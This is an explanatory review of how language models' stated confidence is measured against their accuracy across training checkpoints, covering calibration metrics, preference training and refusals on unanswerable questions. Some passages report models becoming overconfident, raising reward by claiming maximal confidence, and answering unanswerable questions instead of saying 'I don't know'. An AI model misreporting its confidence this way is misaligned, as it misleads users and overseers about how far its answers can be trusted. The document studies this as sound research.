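# Measuring whether a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy as training proceeds

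## What calibration and self-knowledge mean, and how they are scored

Language models tend to give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. A partial remedy is to have the model state how likely its answer is to be right. This figure, the model's *stated confidence*, helps a reader only to the extent that it matches how often the model is right. Statisticians call this match *calibration*. If a model is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. One early source of the idea is weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950.

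Training can change both a model's accuracy and its stated confidence. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, called *checkpoints*, and a later checkpoint usually gets more questions right than an earlier one. Its stated confidence may rise as much as its accuracy, rise more, or stay the same. To find out which, researchers give every checkpoint the same test and compare the scores. This is difficult, mostly because the most popular calibration score can improve even when the model's confidence has not changed.

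### What a model can report about itself

The most familiar kind of confidence report is about an answer that already exists. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer questions and then showed each model its own answer with the options "True" and "False". They measured the probability the model gave to "True" and called it P(True). P(True) should track whether the answer is correct, which is a fact about the world, and the same check could be used on an answer someone else wrote.

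A model can also estimate, before it answers a question, the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues called this P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is a claim about the model itself, since different models know different things. To get the correct value for a question, they sampled 30 answers and took the fraction that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of about 0.67. This fraction is not quite the same as knowledge. In a counterexample they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 picks at random and is right about three times in four.

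The difference between P(True) and P(IK) affects their scores. Because a model samples its answers, it may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of tries and predicts 0.6. Its error is zero when measured against the success rate, but when measured against one sampled answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the gap between these two errors always equals the variance of correctness across samples. A report made after the answer, such as P(True), can in principle avoid this penalty because the model can see the particular answer.

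Studies disagree on whether models judge their own accuracy better after answering than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 samples per subject area and found that confidence stated after answering was almost always better calibrated and more predictive of correctness. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, cite two earlier comparisons in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. A test therefore has to ask for confidence at the same point every time. When Barkan and colleagues tested advance estimates on 1,140 Python programming tasks, they turned off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate.

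Training further complicates advance estimates because the correct estimate changes as the model does. A model that predicts 60% on problems it used to solve 60% of the time is underconfident once it solves 80% of them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by labelling the questions twice. The model is trained on labels from repeated attempts by its initial version, then tested against fresh labels from its trained version.

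*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) defines *self-knowledge* as a model's ability to separate feasible from infeasible tasks. It treats this as a different problem from estimating uncertainty, because calibrated confidence does not guarantee that a model is consistent about what it knows. The difference seems to be partly one of degree, since "feasible" is close to a P(IK) rounded up to yes. It is sharper for questions that have no answer and for tasks the model isn't equipped to do, such as drawing a picture with a text-only system, where a success rate has little meaning. Yes-or-no verdicts also need different scoring, either plain accuracy or F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items flagged as unanswerable that really are) and recall (the share of unanswerable items that the model flagged).

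### Where the confidence figure comes from

For an answer that already exists, researchers have three main ways of getting a number. They can read it from the token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the question $x$, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a model gives every token in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.95, the product is only 0.60. Many researchers therefore take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95. The model's measured confidence in an answer thus depends on the convention. Researchers can also ask the model to give a number in the text of its reply, which is what this report means by stated confidence, or sample several answers and count how many agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration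 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probabilities are available without extra prompting, but users and downstream software normally see only the text.

Different ways of measuring confidence give different results, so these numbers are not interchangeable. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested several methods on the same 99 trivia questions with two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. For DeepSeek's answers, the calibration error was 0.029 when the model stated its confidence alongside the answer and 0.133 when a second request measured P(True). Agreement among three extra samples was the weakest guide to correctness for both models because the samples often repeated the same mistake. All three agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers. Rephrasing the request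 for confidence while holding the answers fixed shifted the reported confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. The study is small, but shifts of that size are as large as many differences between checkpoints, so changing the prompt halfway through a training run could be mistaken for an effect of training.

### Calibration, discrimination and their formulas

Take $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $z_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is perfect when, for every confidence level $p$,

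$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

With a finite test there are rarely enough answers at exactly 73% to check this directly, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, averaged over the $M$ bins in proportion to their size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

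Zero is perfect. ECE treats too much and too little confidence alike. To isolate overconfidence, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report *positive calibration error* (PCE), which keeps only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m) > \mathrm{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

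*Discrimination* is a separate virtue: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

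$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidence figures matters here. A model could halve every figure it states and keep exactly the same AUROC, while its calibration might be ruined.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

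$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the score needs no bins.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score passes the strict test, and the algebra is short. Let the true chance of being right be $p$ and the report be $c$. The expected score is

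$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = p$ and nowhere else. The leftover $p(1-p)$ is uncertainty that honest reporting cannot remove. Compare the plain absolute difference, $|c - z|$, which looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is $p(1-c) + (1-p)c$, a straight line in $c$, so anyone with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that Brier already remarked, when proposing the score, that a forecaster could not "game" it.

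ECE has no such protection. A model that gets 80% of a test right and states 80% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The model's right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so a user can't use it to decide which ones to check.

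The Brier score covers both virtues at once, and one can take it apart again. Group the answers by the confidence value they received, with $n_k$ answers at value $q_k$, of which a fraction $\bar{q}_k$ are right. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the split as

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{q}_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, \bar{q}_k(1-\bar{q}_k).$$

The left-hand sum measures calibration. The right-hand sum, called *refinement*, is small when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it rewards confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

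### Three checkpoints on the same 100 questions

Suppose a developer tests three checkpoints of one model on 100 questions. Checkpoint A answers 60 correctly and states 90% confidence in every answer. Checkpoint B answers 80 correctly with the same stated confidence. Checkpoint C also answers 80 correctly, but it states 95% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 76 are correct, and 20% in the other 20, of which 4 are correct.

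| | Right | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 | 0.35 |

Checkpoints A and B each have one occupied bin, so their ECE is 0.90 minus their accuracy. Every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, so their AUROC is 0.5. Checkpoint C has two occupied bins, and accuracy equals confidence in both (76/80 is 95% and 4/20 is 20%), so its ECE is 0. Its 80 right and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 16 = 1,216 of them and ties in 368. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,216 + 184)/1,600 = 0.875.

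The model's reports about itself improve from B to C, with accuracy unchanged, but not from A to B. Between A and B, ECE falls by two thirds and the Brier score by almost half only because accuracy rises. B still states 90% confidence after every answer, right or wrong, as A did. PCE has the same flaw, dropping from 0.30 to 0.10, although Ma and colleagues introduce it right after warning that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves.

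Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, put this in general form. If a model always gives confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q).$$

For an overconfident model whose $q$ is above one half, both fall as $a$ rises. (For an underconfident model, ECE can rise instead. If the model's confidence stayed at 50%, its ECE would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 between the accuracies of A and B.) The effect is large in practice. Across 40 averages for pairs of real models, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67. Once Yang, Zhang and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the ranking of small against large models reversed in up to 53% of comparisons, depending on the setting.

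They propose two main controls. One keeps only the questions that both checkpoints get right or both get wrong, which makes their accuracies equal. If B gets right everything that A did, this leaves 80 questions with 60 right, and both checkpoints have an ECE of 0.15, so the apparent gain disappears. But this control discards every question that only one checkpoint gets right, and those are the questions on which training made a difference. The other control keeps all the questions but reweights right and wrong answers until the accuracies match. At A's accuracy of 60%, B's ECE goes back up to 0.30, as it should.

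Reweighting can make a well-calibrated checkpoint look miscalibrated. Checkpoint C was perfectly calibrated on the original test, but reweighting the questions in the same way to bring its accuracy down to 60% raises its ECE to about 0.09, because its confidence matched its accuracy only on the original mix of questions. The adjusted ECE is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints but describes any single checkpoint poorly.

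An easier precaution is to report accuracy, average confidence, and average confidence on wrong answers next to every ECE. The Brier score can also be compared with a simple baseline. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that always predicting the overall success rate $q$ earns a score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B and C. A and B both do worse than their baselines and C does far better, so the comparison clearly distinguishes B from C.

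### Bins, sample size and error bars

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and 50 at 90%, and gets 40 right in each group. If all the answers go in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is zero. If each group has its own bin, ECE is 0.10. Binning conventions differ between papers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default.

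Narrower bins make ECE noisier. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% when it states 80% confidence will rarely get exactly 80 out of 100 questions right, and because ECE takes absolute values, misses in either direction increase it. With all 100 answers in one bin, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 on average. If the confidences vary slightly around 80% and the researcher sorts them into ten bins of ten, chance produces about 0.10, as much as checkpoint B's entire ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that for squared calibration error, the upward bias of the simple estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins divided by the number of questions. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found less bias with bins of equal count than with bins of equal width. It also proposes ECE-sweep, which uses as many equal-count bins as possible while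 accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. These problems matter little with tens of thousands of questions, but many tests of language models have only a few hundred.

A series of checkpoints is used to measure change, so the error bar should be calculated for the change itself. ECE falls by 0.20 between A and B. If each had answered a different random set of 100 questions, the standard error of that fall would be about 0.063. If both had answered the same 100, and B had got right every question that A did, it would be 0.040, because a hard question is then hard for both and the difficulty cancels out. Using the same questions takes no extra work and here reduces the standard error by more than a third.

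Researchers usually compute the error bar with a *paired bootstrap*. They draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original, then recompute both scores on that list and record the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Meyer and colleagues used 2,000 draws when they averaged DeepSeek's stated confidence with sample agreement. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973, but the interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086, which includes zero. Their models made only eight or nine errors each, and AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so the result depends heavily on a few questions. This problem is worse for more accurate checkpoints because they make fewer errors.

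### Labels from outside the model, and labels from inside

Every formula above contains the label $z_i$, which usually comes from an answer key, a set of software tests or human judgment. Testing a model against such labels is called *extrinsic* evaluation. P(IK) is also extrinsic, because an answer key determines which of the model's 30 sampled answers are right. Tests that use questions people have labelled in advance as answerable or unanswerable are extrinsic too.

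*Intrinsic* evaluation uses only the model's own outputs. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, let models set their own boundaries of feasibility and then measured how consistently the models kept to them. Kale and Dhami use both kinds of test on the same checkpoints, and argue that data from the model itself suit a property as internal as self-knowledge. Their argument has some merit, since an answer key written by people may misplace the line between possible and impossible tasks for a given model. But a model that always calls every impossible task feasible would be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if errors are less repeatable than right answers, and some errors do repeat, as with the four DeepSeek errors that three further samples all endorsed.

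External labels can also be wrong, and a correct, confident answer that is mislabeled as wrong looks the same as overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues checked the supposed mistakes by hand, they found correct answers that automatic matching had rejected, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting these labels and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909.

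### Checkpoints, iterations and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text (*pre-training*), then adjust it for use (*post-training*). A checkpoint can come from any point in either stage. When training runs in repeated rounds, each round is a *training iteration*. Kale and Dhami, for instance, ran up to 30 iterations and tested the model after every fifth.

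Much of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model samples answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an update makes answers with high rewards more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model, which is a second network that scores the answers. An answer that passes the check gets a fixed reward, and any other answer gets zero.

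A common algorithm for the update is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Say the reward is 1 for a right answer and six of eight samples are right. Then $m$ is 0.75 and $\sigma$ about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update makes answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. With only two right out of eight, a right answer is worth +1.73, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no answer stands out from its group and the question contributes nothing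 to the advantage. Stated confidence appears nowhere in this calculation unless the developer writes it into the reward. A right answer at 55% and a right answer at 99% earn the same.

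## Confidence before and after preference training, and across model releases

The oldest comparison of this kind uses only two checkpoints, a model at the end of pre-training and the same model after *preference training*, which adjusts it toward responses that people prefer. In the best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) was long the standard algorithm for the last step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) is an alternative that needs less compute because it trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Before RLHF or DPO, developers usually do *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to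 imitate example responses token by token, as in pre-training.

Preference training usually makes a model's token probabilities much too confident. The evidence on stated confidence is messier.

### What Anthropic's models knew in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues studied four Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any preference training. On multiple-choice questions, they took the probability the model assigned to each option's letter as its confidence in that option. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt contained a few solved examples. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

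P(True) extends the method to open questions by making "True" and "False" the options. It worked poorly without examples, with most values close to 50%. It worked best with 20 examples in the prompt and several of the model's other sampled answers listed for comparison. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because a better checkpoint makes mistakes that are harder to spot, so its P(True) scores could fall even if its judgment had improved.

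*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* estimates P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, by adding an extra output to the model and fine-tuning the whole network to predict its success rate on each question. The paper also tried having the model write out a percentage, but did not pursue this after early experiments showed no major gains, so its main P(IK) results do not measure stated confidence.

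After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, the AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score was a poor 0.194. P(IK) was usually higher for problems the model would get right than for those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data lowered the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model predicted failure almost everywhere and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

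P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pre-training data. On trivia questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The model that answered correctly had the higher average in both cases, but only by about 0.05 and 0.07, which suggests that general difficulty accounts for much of the prediction.

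Their test of a preference-trained model was, in their words, a "quick experiment". The model looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a single adjustment largely fixed it. The adjustment uses a *temperature* $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each option to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$, which turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71% when there are two options. The same temperature worked on three evaluations. Since temperature never changes which option ranks first, this suggests that preference training had mostly exaggerated the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

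### GPT-4 and the "calibration cost"

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison famous with two plots. Both used the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The pre-trained model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because the model scored about the same on a separate set of multiple-choice exam questions before post-training (73.7%) and after it (74.0%). OpenAI did not disclose the details of its training method, so the plots don't show which part of post-training was responsible.

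Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, repeated the comparison on open-weight models, whose developers publish both versions. They call the loss of calibration the "calibration cost" of instruction tuning, and use "instruction tuning" to mean all alignment-related post-training, not just preference training. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE after post-training, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

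| Model | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after | ECE after | Accuracy + ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 0.07 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, so nearly all of the increase in ECE comes from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

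Some of the loss in calibration is reversible. Hu and colleagues blended the weights of each pre-trained model with those of its post-trained version, which requires no further training. An even blend of the two Gemma-3-12B models scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, higher than either original model, and its ECE was 0.27 instead of 0.53. But its score for following instructions dropped from 77% to 48%. A blend with 90% of the post-trained weights kept that score at 76%, but its ECE was still 0.43, and its score on a toxicity test fell from 86 to 58 (higher is safer). Blending seems more useful as evidence about where the overconfidence comes from than as a way to fix a deployed chatbot. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing the weights.

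### Why the probabilities become too confident

The most general explanation concerns what each kind of training rewards. Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text, and this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose there are two possible answers to a question, and the model gives one of them 70% in cases where it is right only 60% of the time. Its expected loss is

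$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model that way. Reinforcement learning has no such pull toward 60%. If a right answer earns 1 and the model gives the better answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. Scores from human preferences work the same way, since the model earns most by always giving the response with the highest expected score. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, which limits the sharpening but doesn't turn it into a reward for calibration.

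*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a theory. It proves that a model is perfectly calibrated, in the paper's sense, exactly when no adjustment of its answers based on its own confidence would reduce its loss. It conjectures that pre-training finds any loss-reducing adjustment of this kind that is easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Beyond the proved equivalence, the paper offers only experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

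The experiments sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, pre-trained models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. The most useful comparison for this question is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the pre-trained model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better, as the theory predicts, since SFT uses cross-entropy, as pre-training does. Because it tests SFT separately from DPO, this comparison narrows down the cause more than the GPT-4 plots could. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

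If the theory is right, further SFT should improve calibration, and there is some evidence that it does. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and restored its calibration with SFT on benchmark tasks and questions about its own answers. More reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because accuracy rose.

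Another, more specific explanation applies to DPO, which widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses even when people barely preferred one to the other, so the model becomes confident about preferences that are partly noise. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits Kim and colleagues with proving this.

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among pre-trained models that answered directly, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. Both results may hold, because the first group measured confidence by agreement among samples and the second by the probabilities of option letters. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that pre-trained models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. On grade-school problems, the models' most common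 answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Calibration can therefore suffer from reasoning before answering as well as from preference training, and today's frontier models usually reason first.

### The number the model writes

All of these results come from token probabilities or repeated samples, and stated confidence may not change in the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in what it writes, or the reverse. OpenAI did not test whether preference training ruins a chatbot's ability to say how sure it is, although the GPT-4 plots are often taken as proof that it does.

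*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread over a range of values before preference training and were mostly at the top of the scale afterwards.

They suspected that the reward models were causing the overconfidence. To test this, they took pairs of responses from a standard reward-model benchmark and attached random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were identical apart from the confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident one higher, even when the response was one that people had rejected. A model trained against such a reward model can therefore easily raise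 its reward a little by writing "10".

The bias is clear, but its effect in ordinary training is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO worsens calibration, yet for Llama3-8B, one of their two main models, ECE fell after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning). Accuracy rose in all nine. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 99% before PPO and nearly 100% after. AUROC was barely above chance both times, so the model's confidence still hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The accuracy confound described earlier makes preference training look better for calibration here than it was, and ECE alone would have hidden the problem.

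A variant of the experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism. Ordinary training prompts seldom ask for confidence, so the reward model's bias has few chances to affect training. Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, without changing the reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama3-8B's AUROC without written reasoning then fell to 0.51, from 0.59 after SFT. Its accuracy and ECE added up to 0.997, which implies that it claimed near certainty on nearly every question. They then used a reward model trained to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.12 with almost the same accuracy, but AUROC only recovered to 0.56, so the model was less overconfident but not much better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence.

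Part of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. If so, a test that puts the model's answer in the user's turn will measure lower confidence than one that uses a follow-up question in the same conversation.

### Newer frontier models

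An early comparison between releases found that high confidence was much more reliable in GPT-4 than in its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. Among answers with a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 got 93% right and GPT-3.5 got 55%. But GPT-4 was also much more accurate overall, and results at one confidence level don't show whether its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones any better.

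Developers of frontier models publish so little about calibration that it is hard to say whether their models have since become better calibrated or only more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Plots like OpenAI's before-and-after ones for GPT-4 did not become standard in these documents, so readers cannot use them to track calibration from one release to the next.

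Benchmark maintainers could fill the gap. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But rising accuracy confounds calibration error most on a test like this, where models start near zero and improve quickly. The post-trained Gemma models show the effect across sizes. From the smallest to the largest, ECE falls from 0.66 to 0.48, even though average confidence appears to rise from about 80% to 96%.

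The small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues from September 2026 gives current figures for two models, though not for successive versions of either.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence measure | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | P(True), second request | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | Stated with the answer | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
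| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | P(True), second request | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.959 |

These models separate right answers from wrong ones far better than Leng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did, but the questions were different and probably easier for them. If each model had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence, the Brier score would have been about 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Claude. Both models' stated confidence scores better than that. DeepSeek's P(True) does not, because it was too low, averaging 78% for answers that were right 91% of the time, which shows that a current model need not be overconfident.

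The ranking of the two models also depends on the prompt used to elicit confidence. DeepSeek has the lower ECE when the model states its confidence with its answer, and Claude has the lower ECE on P(True). Each model made only eight or nine errors, so neither difference is reliable. Still, comparisons between releases can depend on the prompt in the same way, because a prompt that suits one release may not suit the next.

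A new release also typically changes the pre-training data, the post-training recipe and the amount of reasoning before an answer at once, and outsiders can't undo any of these changes. Sometimes they can't even run both models with the same settings. Meyer and colleagues set DeepSeek's sampling temperature to zero for its stated confidence, but they could not choose a temperature on the Claude service. They also caution that a provider may update a model in ways that change its calibration. Even a perfectly run comparison of two releases would show only that calibration differed, whereas the three Mistral versions share their pre-training, so researchers can trace the change to a single stage of training.

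## Refusals on answerable and unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning

A model can also report its confidence by declining to answer. "I don't know" is a crude report with only two values, but researchers can count it at every checkpoint. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, counted it in four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. After training, all four said "I don't know" less often to questions that nobody can answer. Song and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax". (Refusal in this section means declining for want of an answer, not on safety grounds.)

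### The test questions

The older of their two main question sources is SelfAware, a dataset from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Yin, Sun and colleagues collected 2,858 apparently unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. Some have no scientific consensus ("Are we alone in the universe"), and others ask for a personal preference or a guess about the future. For contrast, they added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

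Yin and colleagues used F1 to score how well models detected unanswerable questions. GPT-4 reached 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. A model that always refused would score about 47% on the full dataset, because it would have perfect recall but only 31% precision.

Song and colleagues built the other source, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), by having OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite competition problems so that they no longer had an answer. The model could delete key information, make it ambiguous, add unrealistic conditions, ask about an object that isn't in the problem, or remove the question.

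In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. The SUM version leaves out "starting with 1", so the problem no longer has a single answer. For example, erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 gives the same average. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

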